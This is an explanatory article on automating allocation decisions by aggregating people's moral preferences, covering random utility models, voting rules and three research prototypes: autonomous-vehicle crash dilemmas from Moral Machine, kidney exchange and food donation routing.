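# Aggregating stakeholder preferences to automate allocation decisions: autonomous vehicles, kidneys and donated food

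## What does it mean to settle an allocation by aggregating people's preferences?

Preference aggregation means combining many people's views about a set of options into a single decision. Elections do this with ballots, and economists, political theorists, mathematicians and philosophers study the possible methods in a field called social choice theory. Since about 2016, some computer scientists, working with philosophers and psychologists, have proposed that when an algorithm must decide who bears a harm or who receives a scarce good, it should follow the combined moral preferences of many people. Researchers have built prototypes for unavoidable crashes of autonomous vehicles, kidney exchange and the distribution of donated food.

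### What the rules leave open

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) opens with a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it hits a wall and kills its three passengers, one of them a young girl. If it swerves, it kills a male athlete and his dog, who are crossing the street on a red light. The paper would put the choice to a vote only if every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law didn't settle what the car should do.

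In a kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible living donor swap donors with one another. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The type A patient can swap with either of the others but not with both. Medical compatibility and the aim of doing as many transplants as possible narrow the choice in any exchange, but here they don't decide between the two swaps, because each yields two transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, use this example to show where a judgement about the patients themselves could enter, for instance if one type B patient is 30 years old and the other is 70.

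The third decision is which charity should receive a donation of surplus food. A grocery store in Pittsburgh calls 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that passes such food on to charities, and offers a carload, about 60 meals. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, counted 380 eligible recipient organisations in the nonprofit's database.Donations can't go to organisations that don't handle the type of food on offer or won't be open for at least two hours before six in the evening. Many may remain. Choosing the nearest saves a volunteer driver's time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the nearest charity is often not the neediest. These filters don't settle how many extra minutes of driving are justified to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

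### Why automate the rest

Freedman and colleagues give several reasons why people might leave a moral decision to a computer, and these fit the three cases fairly well. A car with failed brakes has only a split second to act, which is too little time to consult a human. In kidney exchange, once a swap can involve three or more patient-donor pairs, finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the pool grows. Exchanges therefore rely on optimisation software, and any priority among patients has to be entered into it as a number.

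A single food donation is too small to justify a committee meeting, but on a busy day each dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue handles over 100 of them. A fifth of the recipient organisations had ended up with 70 per cent of the donations, though nobody had chosen this as a policy. Lee and colleagues attributed the imbalance to convenience and to dispatchers remembering the charities they had served recently.

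These reasons support having a rule ready in advance, but they don't by themselves support taking it from a survey. A manufacturer, a regulator or a committee could write the rule instead. Committees already do this in kidney exchange, often in a way that Freedman and colleagues call opaque and ad hoc.

### From answers to a decision

If a food donation could go to any of three charities, each charity is an *alternative*, one of the options to choose between. Travel time and the neighbourhood's poverty rate are *features*, recorded properties of an alternative. Someone has to pick the features before anyone answers a question, and any property they leave out cannot directly affect the result.

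The choice of features is already a moral one, and researchers made it differently for each prototype. The kidney researchers asked 100 people which properties of a patient should and should not count, then used the three most popular categories to describe their hypothetical patients. Lee and colleagues drew their eight features from earlier interviews with people involved with the charity, and left out addresses and types of organisation because these might suggest the race, gender or age of the people served. The vehicle data, by contrast, include gender and profession, which Noothigattu and colleagues call contentious.

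Next, people answer questions about what they prefer. They may be *stakeholders*, meaning people or organisations that run, use or are affected by the allocation, or they may have no connection to it. Any method of finding out people's preferences is called *preference elicitation*. All three prototypes use *pairwise comparisons*, questions that show two alternatives and ask which should be chosen. For example, a volunteer driver might be shown one charity ten minutes away with a 10 per cent poverty rate and another 40 minutes away with a 50 per cent rate, and choose the nearer one.

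A computer can use a few dozen such answers to fit a *preference model*, a formula that predicts how this driver would rank charities she has never seen. The simplest form is a weighted sum, and the list of weights is her *weight vector*. Suppose her formula subtracts 4 points for every ten minutes of travel and adds 1 point for every ten percentage points of poverty. A food pantry manager's formula subtracts 1 and adds 4, and a dispatcher's subtracts 1 and adds 1.

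| Charity | Travel | Poverty | Driver's score | Manager's score | Dispatcher's score | Borda points | Averaged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 min | 10% | −3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 40 min | 50% | −11 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 20 min | 40% | −4 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Each of the three people puts a different charity first, so the designers need an *aggregation rule*, a method that turns many rankings or models into one decision. Under the *Borda count*, a charity here earns 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and none for a last. Charity C wins, although only the dispatcher ranked it first. The designers could instead average the three weight vectors, which gives −2 for travel and +2 for poverty, and score the charities with this *averaged model*. C wins again, though the two methods need not agree. Its score of 4 is also the mean of the scores that the three people's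 own models gave it (−4, 14 and 2). *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, a 2026 paper on heart transplants, likewise interprets following the averaged model as maximising the stakeholders' average welfare, as measured by their own formulas.

When the next donation arrives, the stored models rank the new charities without anyone answering more questions. Letting models vote on each new case in place of the people they represent is called *virtual democracy*. Procaccia (2026), who worked on both the vehicle and the food prototypes, teaches it in terms of data collection, learning and aggregation.

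*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes designs that fit one model to everyone's pooled raw answers, designs that fit a model for each person and have the models vote, and designs that merge those individual models into one. The kidney prototype pooled its answers. The vehicle prototype fitted 1.3 million individual models and averaged them, because a car has no time to run them all. Only the food prototype kept every model separate and had them vote on each donation.

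### The argument for asking people

Noothigattu and colleagues start from the problem that automated ethical decisions would ideally follow a formal statement of the correct ethical principles, but philosophers have not agreed on one after centuries of debate. People do have opinions about particular dilemmas, and a researcher can collect and combine these to make decisions without such a statement.

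The idea comes from two short position papers. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) imagined people and machines making decisions together, and asked whether ethical principles could enter the process as the preferences of an extra, dummy participant. They warned that combining preferences may produce outcomes that follow no ethical principle, and they wanted a procedure in which preferences could not override principles. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) were more hopeful. They wrote that where people disagree, a system need not dictate one true answer. It could adopt the values of a particular person or group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or let models of many people's values vote. The vehicle prototype uses voting. It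 also partly addresses the concern of Greene and colleagues, since designers could add agreed principles over time and use the vote only where those principles don't settle the decision.

Conitzer and colleagues also argued against the complaint that a machine trained on human judgements can never be morally better than humans. If individuals make idiosyncratic moral mistakes, these may cancel out when many judgements are combined, and the aggregate may be better than any one person. This is in slight tension with the claim that the principles are missing, since a mistake presupposes something to be mistaken about. Both can be true if there are better and worse answers that nobody has managed to write down. But aggregation only cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, so a prejudice that most voters share will remain. Freedman and colleagues recognise that leaving race out of the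 patient descriptions stops an algorithm from learning to use it directly, but that subtler bias may remain.

The case for the food prototype is different. Lee and colleagues argue that people who help make a rule have better reason to accept it, and that they know things about their own needs that a developer does not. This argument does not require the combined answer to be morally correct, but it depends heavily on who takes part, which later sections discuss.

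### Describing, predicting and justifying

Researchers can use survey answers to describe what respondents prefer, to predict what the same respondents would say about a new case, or to argue that an action is justified. Writers on the subject easily shift from one of these uses to another.

The vehicle data come from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors crash dilemmas and asks what the car should do. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad, one of the researchers behind the website, said its original purpose was purely descriptive. Awad also helped develop the voting system, which began with the realisation that the same data could be used to automate decisions.

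Predicting people's judgements accurately can even conflict with making good decisions. People often answer differently when a survey describes the same dilemma in different words. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a system meant to mirror human judgement would have to reproduce this inconsistency, while a system meant to make coherent moral judgements might have to avoid it. Predicted choices also don't measure moral value. If people favour the younger of two patients nine times in ten, that figure shows how reliably they choose her, but not that her transplant is worth nine times as much. Noothigattu and colleagues raise this objection to the weights in the kidney prototype.

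The step from prediction to justification has drawn the heaviest criticism. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), on a program called Delphi that predicts moral judgements, illustrates the gap with the sentences "people think abandoning babies is bad" and "abandoning babies is bad". The first is a claim about people that a survey could check. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that the use of Moral Machine data jumps from the first kind of claim to the second. Adding more people does not obviously help. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that combined preferences are still facts about what people prefer, and people may have answered out of personal desire or prejudice.

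This criticism is right about the logic, but it proves less than it seems to. The argument needs a moral premise to connect the survey with the decision, and a supporter can supply one by saying that where people disagree and something must be done, the decision should follow a fair combination of the views of those it affects. Democracies rest on something like that premise. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that such moves only relocate the gap, because assuming a framework (say, that a person's values take the form of a utility function) is itself a moral commitment. It is one, and supporters need to defend it openly. The premise about fair combination also lends little support to a poll of whoever happened to visit a website, and more to one that reached the people who will live with the outcome.

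### How far the prototypes got

Here, a *prototype* is a system that researchers tested on surveys, simulations or past data, and a *system in operation* is one that decides real cases. All three of these systems are prototypes.

| | Who answered | How many | What the algorithm decided | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (Noothigattu and colleagues) | Visitors to the Moral Machine website | 1,303,778 people, 18,254,285 comparisons | Whom a car with failed brakes spares | Computer tests on dilemmas built from the survey's features |
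| Kidneys (Freedman and colleagues) | Paid online workers | 100 on features, 289 on comparisons | Which patients get a kidney when several solutions give equally many transplants | Simulations of an exchange |
| Food (Lee and colleagues) | Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations of 412 Food Rescue | 23 participants | A ranked list of charities, from which a dispatcher chooses | A run on 1,760 past donations |

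Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real kidney exchange, which would first have to consult patients, donors, surgeons and other stakeholders. Noothigattu and colleagues call their implementation a proof of concept and claim only that it can arguably make "credible" decisions.

Real institutions have nonetheless used some parts of the method. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) reports that policymakers in the United States have used preference elicitation in designing organ allocation rules, though with a different technique, the analytic hierarchy process. 412 Food Rescue now uses a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of work with Lee and other researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, an account by the tool's developer, Food Rescue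 Hero, describes a ranking that removes charities that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are close to the donor or have not had a donation for a while. The account does not mention stakeholders' models or a vote.

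## How do a few dozen answers become a rule for new cases?

All three prototypes use a statistical tool called a *random utility model* to extend people's answers to cases nobody asked about. The model treats a person's choice between two alternatives as partly a matter of chance, which lets a computer turn a few dozen answers, some of them inconsistent with one another, into a single set of weights.

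### A typical value plus noise

In a random utility model, every alternative has a typical value for the person choosing. Each time she compares two alternatives, she perceives their values with some random noise and picks the one that seems higher. The noise seldom reverses the order when the typical values are far apart, but when they are close, she may well answer the same question differently on different days.

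The vehicle and food prototypes both use the *Thurstone-Mosteller* version, in which the noise follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) of the same width for every alternative. If x lists an alternative's features, its typical value is the weighted sum β·x, where β is the person's weight vector. Noothigattu and colleagues give each draw a variance of 1/2, so the difference between two draws has a variance of 1. The probability that the person chooses x over z is then

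Φ(β·(x − z))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. The weights belong to features and not to particular alternatives, which is why the model can score a charity or a crash that no respondent ever saw.

### Fitting the weights

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable, a method statisticians call *maximum likelihood*. A small invented example can be worked by hand.

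Suppose a volunteer driver answers 40 questions, each a choice between two charities. In 20 of them, the charities' neighbourhoods have the same poverty rate but one charity is ten minutes further away, and she picks the nearer one 16 times. In the other 20, the travel times are equal but one neighbourhood's poverty rate is ten percentage points higher, and she picks the charity in the poorer neighbourhood 14 times.

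Let w be how much ten extra minutes count against a charity. The model gives her first 20 answers a probability of Φ(w)¹⁶ × (1 − Φ(w))⁴. The logarithm of this probability is about −11.6 if w is 0.3, −10.0 if w is 0.84 and −15.5 if w is 2. The probability is highest when w is 0.84, where Φ(w) is 0.8, the share of questions in which she picked the nearer charity. The same reasoning gives poverty a weight of 0.52, where Φ is 0.7. Her weight vector is therefore −0.84 for every ten minutes of travel and +0.52 for every ten percentage points of poverty, and it can be used to score three charities she has never seen.

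| Charity | Travel | Poverty | Value to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 min | 20% | −0.84 + 1.04 = 0.20 |
| E | 20 min | 50% | −1.68 + 2.60 = 0.92 |
| F | 30 min | 50% | −2.52 + 2.60 = 0.08 |

Her predicted ranking is E, D, F. According to the model, she would choose E over D about 76 per cent of the time, but D over F only about 55 per cent of the time. The ranking leaves out these probabilities, so a voting rule that uses only rankings can't distinguish her nearly even choice between D and F from a firm preference.

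Real questionnaires change several features at once, so simple percentages don't reveal the weights. The computer instead looks for the β that maximizes the sum of log Φ(β·(chosen − rejected)) over all of a person's answers. The search is easy because log Φ is *concave*, meaning its graph bends downwards everywhere. A sum of concave functions is also concave, so the total has no false peaks where a search could get stuck, and a method that keeps moving uphill will approach the best weights. This made it practical for Noothigattu and colleagues to fit a separate model for each of 1.3 million people.

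The size of the weights also reflects how consistent the driver's answers are. Because the noise has a fixed width, a driver with the same priorities but steadier answers would get larger weights in the same ratio to one another. If she had picked the nearer charity all 20 times, no finite weight would be best, since a larger one would always make her answers more probable. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia describe the same problem in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, for models that give each alternative its own score. Those models can't assign a finite score to an alternative that sometimes wins and never loses.

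The number of answers needed depends on the number of features. Noothigattu and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With ten features and five alternatives, models fitted to 30 answers per voter produced the same winner as the true weights in 84.3 per cent of cases, and models fitted to 100 answers per voter did so in 92.4 per cent. Doubling the number of features lowered these figures to 74.6 and 88.2 per cent. Real people may be harder to predict, because the simulated voters followed the model's assumptions exactly.

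A weighted sum is a fairly crude picture of a moral judgement. It can't express, for example, the view that distance stops mattering once a neighbourhood is poor enough. Lee and colleagues tried neural networks, decision trees and other more flexible models on their participants' answers, but the weighted sum predicted the answers best and was the easiest to explain. Flexible models usually need more data than the few answers each person gave, which probably explains why they predicted less well. The researchers made one allowance for more complicated views by building two models for each participant who cared about the type of food, one for common donations such as bread and one for less common ones such as meat.

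### Scores from contests

The kidney prototype uses the *Bradley-Terry* model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every alternative i has a positive score p_i, and the probability that a respondent chooses i over j is

p_i / (p_i + p_j)

This is also a random utility model. If the value of an alternative is the logarithm of its score, the choice probability depends only on the difference between the two values, as in the Thurstone-Mosteller model. The curve has a slightly different shape from Φ.

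Freedman and colleagues illustrate the method with three imaginary patients and 100 answers about each pair. Respondents choose patient a over patient b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. With a's score set at 1.00, the best-fitting scores are about 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. Only the ratios between scores matter, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the predictions.

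These scores predict that a will beat b 64 times in 100, a will beat c 71 times and b will beat c 59 times. All three predictions are slightly off because, with a's score fixed, the model has only two scores to adjust and three percentages to match. But apart from rounding, the predictions give each patient the correct total number of wins, which is 135 for a, 95 for b and 70 for c.

Freedman and colleagues fitted the model to their survey in two ways. One version gave each of eight patient profiles its own score, and the other calculated a score from the patient's features. Their simulations used the separate profile scores, which work as long as every patient matches one of the eight profiles. Only the version based on features could score a patient who doesn't.

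### Letting every model vote

The Borda count gives m − k points to the alternative in position k of each ranking, where m is the number of alternatives. Lee and colleagues explain it with two voters, one who ranks the alternatives a, b, c and one who ranks them b, c, a. Alternative a gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, b gets 1 + 2 = 3 and c gets 0 + 1 = 1, so the combined ranking is b, a, c. The voters are split evenly between a and b, but b ranks higher because the voter who prefers a puts b second, while the voter who prefers b puts a last.

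The food prototype runs this vote for every donation. Each vote takes about five seconds on average, which is fast enough for a dispatcher but too slow for an autonomous vehicle.

The outcome of a Borda count can depend on which alternatives are on the list, even if nobody changes their mind. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank five alternatives x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With one voter on each side, x beats y by 6 points to 5. If u and v drop out, y beats x by 3 points to 2. For a food charity, adding or removing a few organisations that were never going to win could therefore change which one gets the donation.

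### Putting everyone's answers into one model

Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's pooled answers, as in the kidney prototype, is closely related to voting. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) note in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a Bradley-Terry fit produces the same ranking as the Borda count. An alternative earns one Borda point each time a voter ranks it above another alternative, so if every pair gets the same number of answers, its Borda total is its number of wins. In the example with three patients, the totals of 135, 95 and 70 put the patients in the same order as their fitted scores.

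The match depends on equal numbers of answers and on giving each alternative its own score. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia examined what can happen when some pairs get more answers than others. They call pooling a "leap of faith" because the noise was meant to represent one person's unsteady perception and now also has to represent disagreement between people. Some reassuring properties still hold. If the answers favour a over b, and a does better than b against every other alternative, the fit will not put b ahead of a. An extra answer in favour of a can never lower a's position.

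But the fitted model's ranking can differ from the majority's. In one of the three researchers' examples, a beats b by 3 answers to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. A majority prefers a to each of the others, but both kinds of model rank b first because its lopsided win over c raises its score. The researchers also sampled data on three alternatives at random and kept the cases in which the majorities formed a consistent ranking. The Thurstone-Mosteller fit departed from that ranking in 17.8 per cent of these cases and the Bradley-Terry fit in 16.6 per cent. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a strong preference in one comparison should outweigh a narrow majority in another.

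A worse failure can occur when the pooled score has to be a weighted sum of features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can rank option b above option a even though every voter prefers a. They studied language models, whose developers often fit this kind of model to people's comparisons of responses, but the mathematics applies equally to patients and charities.

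Their example has two features and two groups of voters. The larger group wants more of both. The smaller group wants less of the first and is indifferent to the second, so nobody objects to more of the second. The three alternatives have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group ranks them in that order and the smaller group in reverse. The best fit to these rankings spaces the three scores evenly, which requires a weight of zero on the second feature.

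Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each alternative, and these additions barely change the fit. The copy of (0, 0) has very slightly less of the first feature and somewhat more of the second. Both groups prefer this copy to the original, but the pooled model ranks it lower because the model relies almost entirely on the first feature.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can still fail in this way. They had more success changing the questions. Under some further assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features evenly and the two alternatives in each comparison are always the same distance apart. A real survey would struggle to meet these conditions, but the finding means that the choice of questions can change the combined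 result even when people's preferences stay the same.

### Averaging the weights beforehand

With the vehicle prototype's averaged model, the car only has to score each possible outcome once and choose the highest. Averaging avoids the failure that Ge and colleagues found. If every person's model gives a a higher value than b, the mean of those values is higher for a as well, and the averaged model will agree with them. (It can still go wrong if the individual models misrepresent the people.)

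Noothigattu and colleagues ideally wanted a single model whose predicted rankings matched the whole mix of rankings among the voters, but they saw no straightforward way to compute one, so they settled for matching the voters' average values. For any alternative x, the average of all the voters' noisy values follows a bell curve centred on the mean weight vector times x. The Thurstone-Mosteller model closest to this curve, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, is the one with the same centre. The mean weight vector gives the model the right centre for every alternative.

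This average has a single peak even if the voters fall into two camps. Suppose half of them strongly favour sparing passengers over pedestrians and the other half just as strongly favour the opposite. The mean weight on that feature is zero, so the averaged model gives no weight to something every voter cares about. If one camp were slightly larger, the feature would always count in its favour, which is one way that averaging can harm a minority.

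Averaging also gives more influence to people with larger weights. Suppose three people's models compare outcomes X and Y. Two of the models put X ahead by 0.8, and the third puts Y ahead by 3. In a vote, X would win by two to one. The mean puts Y ahead by about 0.47, and the averaged model would predict that 68 per cent of people choose Y. The third person may care more, and some would say that this should count. But a person can also get large weights by answering very consistently, and it is hard to see why that should give anyone more influence. Lee and colleagues put the weight vectors on a common scale before averaging the models within each stakeholder group to show participants what the group thought.

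In practice, the averaged model may still give the same answer as a full vote most of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters with known weights and compared the averaged model's choices with the winners of a Borda count over the complete mix of predicted rankings. Agreement rose to 93.9 per cent as the number of voters grew, and it was higher still on the Moral Machine data. However, the simulated voters' weights were scattered around one common centre, so the simulation is a poor guide to how averaging would perform with two opposed camps.

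### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The averaged model contains noise, so it gives each possible ranking a probability. Noothigattu and colleagues treat these probabilities as shares of an electorate, so a ranking with a probability of 35 per cent is held by 35 in every 100 imagined voters. Different voting rules often choose different winners from the same electorate, and a designer would normally have to defend one rule over the others. The researchers' main theorem removes the need to choose, using a relation between two alternatives that they call *swap-dominance*.

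One of their examples has three alternatives (a, b and c) and, scaled up, 100 voters. The table pairs each ranking that has a above b with the same ranking after a and b are swapped.

| a above b | Voters | a and b swapped | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 35 | b, a, c | 35 |
| a, c, b | 10 | b, c, a | 10 |
| c, a, b | 10 | c, b, a | 0 |

Alternative a swap-dominates b if, in every row, at least as many voters hold the ranking on the left as hold the one on the right. Here, a swap-dominates b. This condition is much stronger than most voters preferring a to b.

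The proof starts from the fact that the bell curves of noise in a Thurstone-Mosteller model all have the same width. If a has a higher typical value than b, a high draw for a and a low draw for b are more probable together than the same two draws swapped, whatever the draws for the other alternatives. Every ranking with a above b is therefore at least as probable as the same ranking with a and b swapped, which means that a swap-dominates b.

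The next step requires the voting rule to meet three mild conditions. It must be *anonymous*, so it doesn't matter which voter holds which ranking. It must be *neutral*, which means it treats all alternatives alike, so exchanging the names of two alternatives exchanges their results. And it must be *monotonic*, which means that moving an alternative up in some rankings can't turn it from a winner into a loser or help another alternative that was losing. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, meets these conditions. So do the Borda count and the Copeland rule, which counts how many others each alternative beats by a majority.

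Suppose such a rule accepted b as a winner in the table but rejected a. The only row in which the two sides differ is the last, where ten voters rank c, a, b and none rank c, b, a. Now move a below b in those ten rankings. Since a was losing already and has only moved down, it must still lose. But the new electorate is the old one with the names a and b exchanged, so a neutral rule would now have to accept a and reject b. This is a contradiction, and the rule can't have accepted b and rejected a in the first place. (If another alternative stood between a and b, the argument would first move b up to just below a, which can't hurt b or help a.)

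The alternative with the highest modelled value swap-dominates all the others. Every rule must accept at least one alternative, and if it accepts any other, it must accept this one too. The theorem allows ties. In the table, plurality voting gives a and b 45 first places each and accepts both, while the Borda count gives a 135 points, b 125 and c 40, and accepts only a. Since the top alternative always wins or ties, the car's computer can skip the election and choose the outcome with the highest modelled value. This also prevents the problem with the changing list of alternatives. Removing a losing outcome doesn't alter the others' modelled values, so the winner stays the same.

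The theorem is correct, but it applies to the electorate that the single averaged model predicts, and averaging has reduced voters' disagreements to random noise around one set of weights. It does not show that every reasonable rule would agree if the original voters, or their individual models, cast the votes. In the example of the three people, every rule covered by the theorem picks Y from the averaged model, while a majority vote among the three picks X.

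### Voting with imperfect predictions

If the individual models vote separately, as in the food prototype, the choice of voting rule matters again. Their rankings are predictions, and some will be wrong. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for a rule that would usually give the same result on the predicted rankings as on the true ones.

Kahng and colleagues assumed that prediction errors follow the *Mallows model*. Each voter has her own true ranking, and the probability of predicting some other ranking is proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. φ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more noise. If φ is 0.5, two neighbours in the true ranking come out in the right order two times in three, and alternatives further apart do so more often. Voters are free to disagree, because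 the errors here come from the computer's predictions. Researchers usually apply the Mallows model to voters who are all trying to identify one correct ranking, which is a doubtful description of many elections.

Their food models predicted about 90 per cent of pairwise answers correctly. The researchers assumed that this accuracy applied to alternatives some unspecified number of places apart in a ranking, and proved their result for any such number. Applying it to neighbours would have meant that the model almost never confused two charities 30 places apart, which they thought too optimistic.

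The Borda count is robust to these errors. If one alternative leads another by a large enough margin in average points per voter, the probability that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. This is because an error usually moves an alternative only a few places in one person's ranking, which changes its total by only a few points, and with many voters such errors largely cancel.

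Kahng and colleagues also proved that a large family of rules, including the Copeland rule, lacks this protection. These rules follow the majority on every pair whenever the majorities form a consistent ranking. In a version of their construction with 100 voters and 40 charities, 60 voters rank x first and y second, and the other 40 rank y first and x last, so a majority prefers x to y. With φ at 0.5, the predictions will reverse x and y for about 20 of the 60, because the two are neighbours in those rankings, but almost never for the other 40, who place them at opposite ends. The predicted vote is therefore about 60 to 40 for y. A rule that follows majorities will very probably rank y above x by mistake, and more voters would make this error even more likely.

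The Borda count avoids the mistake, but it puts y ahead of x even on the true rankings. There x gets 60 × 39 = 2,340 points and y gets 60 × 38 + 40 × 39 = 3,840, so y wins comfortably with or without errors. That stability will do little to reassure someone who thinks x should win because most voters prefer it. Kahng and colleagues caution that the two theorems are not directly comparable, because the rules measure the gap between alternatives differently. Their argument gives a good reason to use the Borda count if one already accepts its answers on accurate rankings, but it doesn't show that those answers are fairer.

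Their simulations had 100 voters and 40 alternatives, with φ ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. In the runs where the true rankings clustered around a single order, no pair changed places when φ was 0.3 or less. At higher values of φ, closely matched alternatives often changed places, but the error rate fell quickly as the gap in points widened. The food prototype had fewer than a quarter as many voters, so errors had less chance to cancel. The proof also assumes that the errors in different people's models are independent. All the models in the food prototype used the same eight features, so if people cared about something else, many of the models could be wrong in the same direction, however many voters took part.

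## What did the autonomous-vehicle prototype do?

The vehicle prototype used answers from Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that about 2.3 million visitors had made there by December 2017. Noothigattu and colleagues built the prototype from a smaller set of decisions from the same site.

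### The dilemmas

Each dilemma shows a self-driving car with failed brakes and two outcomes, one if the car stays on course and one if it swerves. Either way, one group of one to five characters dies and another lives. The visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers.

The site has 20 characters. They are a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, a male and female athlete, a male and female executive, a male and female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In some dilemmas both groups are crossing the street, and in others one group is inside the car and will die if the car hits a concrete barrier. Pedestrians may have a green light, a red light or no signal.

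A session consists of 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 include two on each of six themes: species, social status, gender, age, fitness and the number of lives. In a gender dilemma, for instance, a girl and a female doctor might face a boy and a male doctor. In a dilemma about numbers, one side has the same characters as the other plus some extra ones. The program also randomly varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is in the car, and who is crossing legally. Awad and colleagues calculate that this gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the completely random ones, so a visitor is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

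At the end of a session, the site shows visitors which characters they spared most often and how their priorities compare with everyone else's. They can share the result with friends or play again. Some may have answered differently when they played again because they had seen this summary, but Awad and colleagues found much the same preferences when they looked only at first sessions.

### What visitors chose

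Awad and colleagues measured each preference as the difference between two probabilities. The probability of sparing a young group was 0.49 higher than that of sparing an elderly one. The car must spare one of the two, so visitors chose the young group roughly 75 times in 100. The preference for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06, which means visitors chose to stay on course about 53 times in 100.

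The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women over men, athletes over large people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Awad and colleagues also compared each character individually with an ordinary adult. Visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat than an adult. They were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The criminal ranked second to last, below the dog and above the cat.

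These results didn't depend much on how the site presented the dilemmas. The preferences went in the same direction on phones and computers, and wherever a dilemma came in the session. They were somewhat stronger among visitors who clicked a button to read a written description, so the pictures may have confused some visitors who didn't read it.

Nearly half a million visitors also answered a survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues divided them by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion, and each of the nine average preferences pointed in the same direction in every group. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, but the tendency was stronger among women. Individuals still disagreed a good deal. Even on whether to spare the young or the old, one of the strongest preferences, about a quarter of the choices went against the majority.

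Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by their nine preferences. Three clusters emerged:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster, with countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

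The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one, which also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality favoured executives over homeless people more strongly.

The site also publishes country scores on a scale from 0, for the country with the weakest preference, to 1, for the country with the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports them for four countries:

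| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's zero means only that it ranked last, not that it was indifferent to the number of deaths. In the country charts of Awad and colleagues, the preference for saving more people runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 on the original scale, so it was clear even in the lowest countries.

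### Who the visitors were

Anyone who found the website could take part, and the researchers did not try to draw a representative sample. About 70 per cent of those who answered the survey were men, and most were college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Each of the 130 countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* pointed out that large parts of Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East were missing from the study's map of participants.

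Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered in the United States by reweighting American answers to match census figures on age, gender, income and education. Only the small preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting assumes, for example, that older women who visited the site resemble those who didn't. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is strong and advise policymakers not to treat the data as definitive evidence of what societies want.

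### From answers to a car's choice

Noothigattu and colleagues turned each outcome in their 18 million comparisons into a list of 23 numbers. Twenty count the characters of each type, one records whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, one records whether they are crossing legally, and the last is the total number of characters.

One dilemma in their paper sets a female doctor and a cat, crossing on a green light, against five passengers: a woman, a male executive, an elderly man, an elderly woman and a girl. The pedestrians' list has a 1 for female doctors, a 1 for cats, zeros for the other 18 types, a total of 2, and codes showing that they are pedestrians and are crossing legally. The passengers' list has five 1s and a total of 5.

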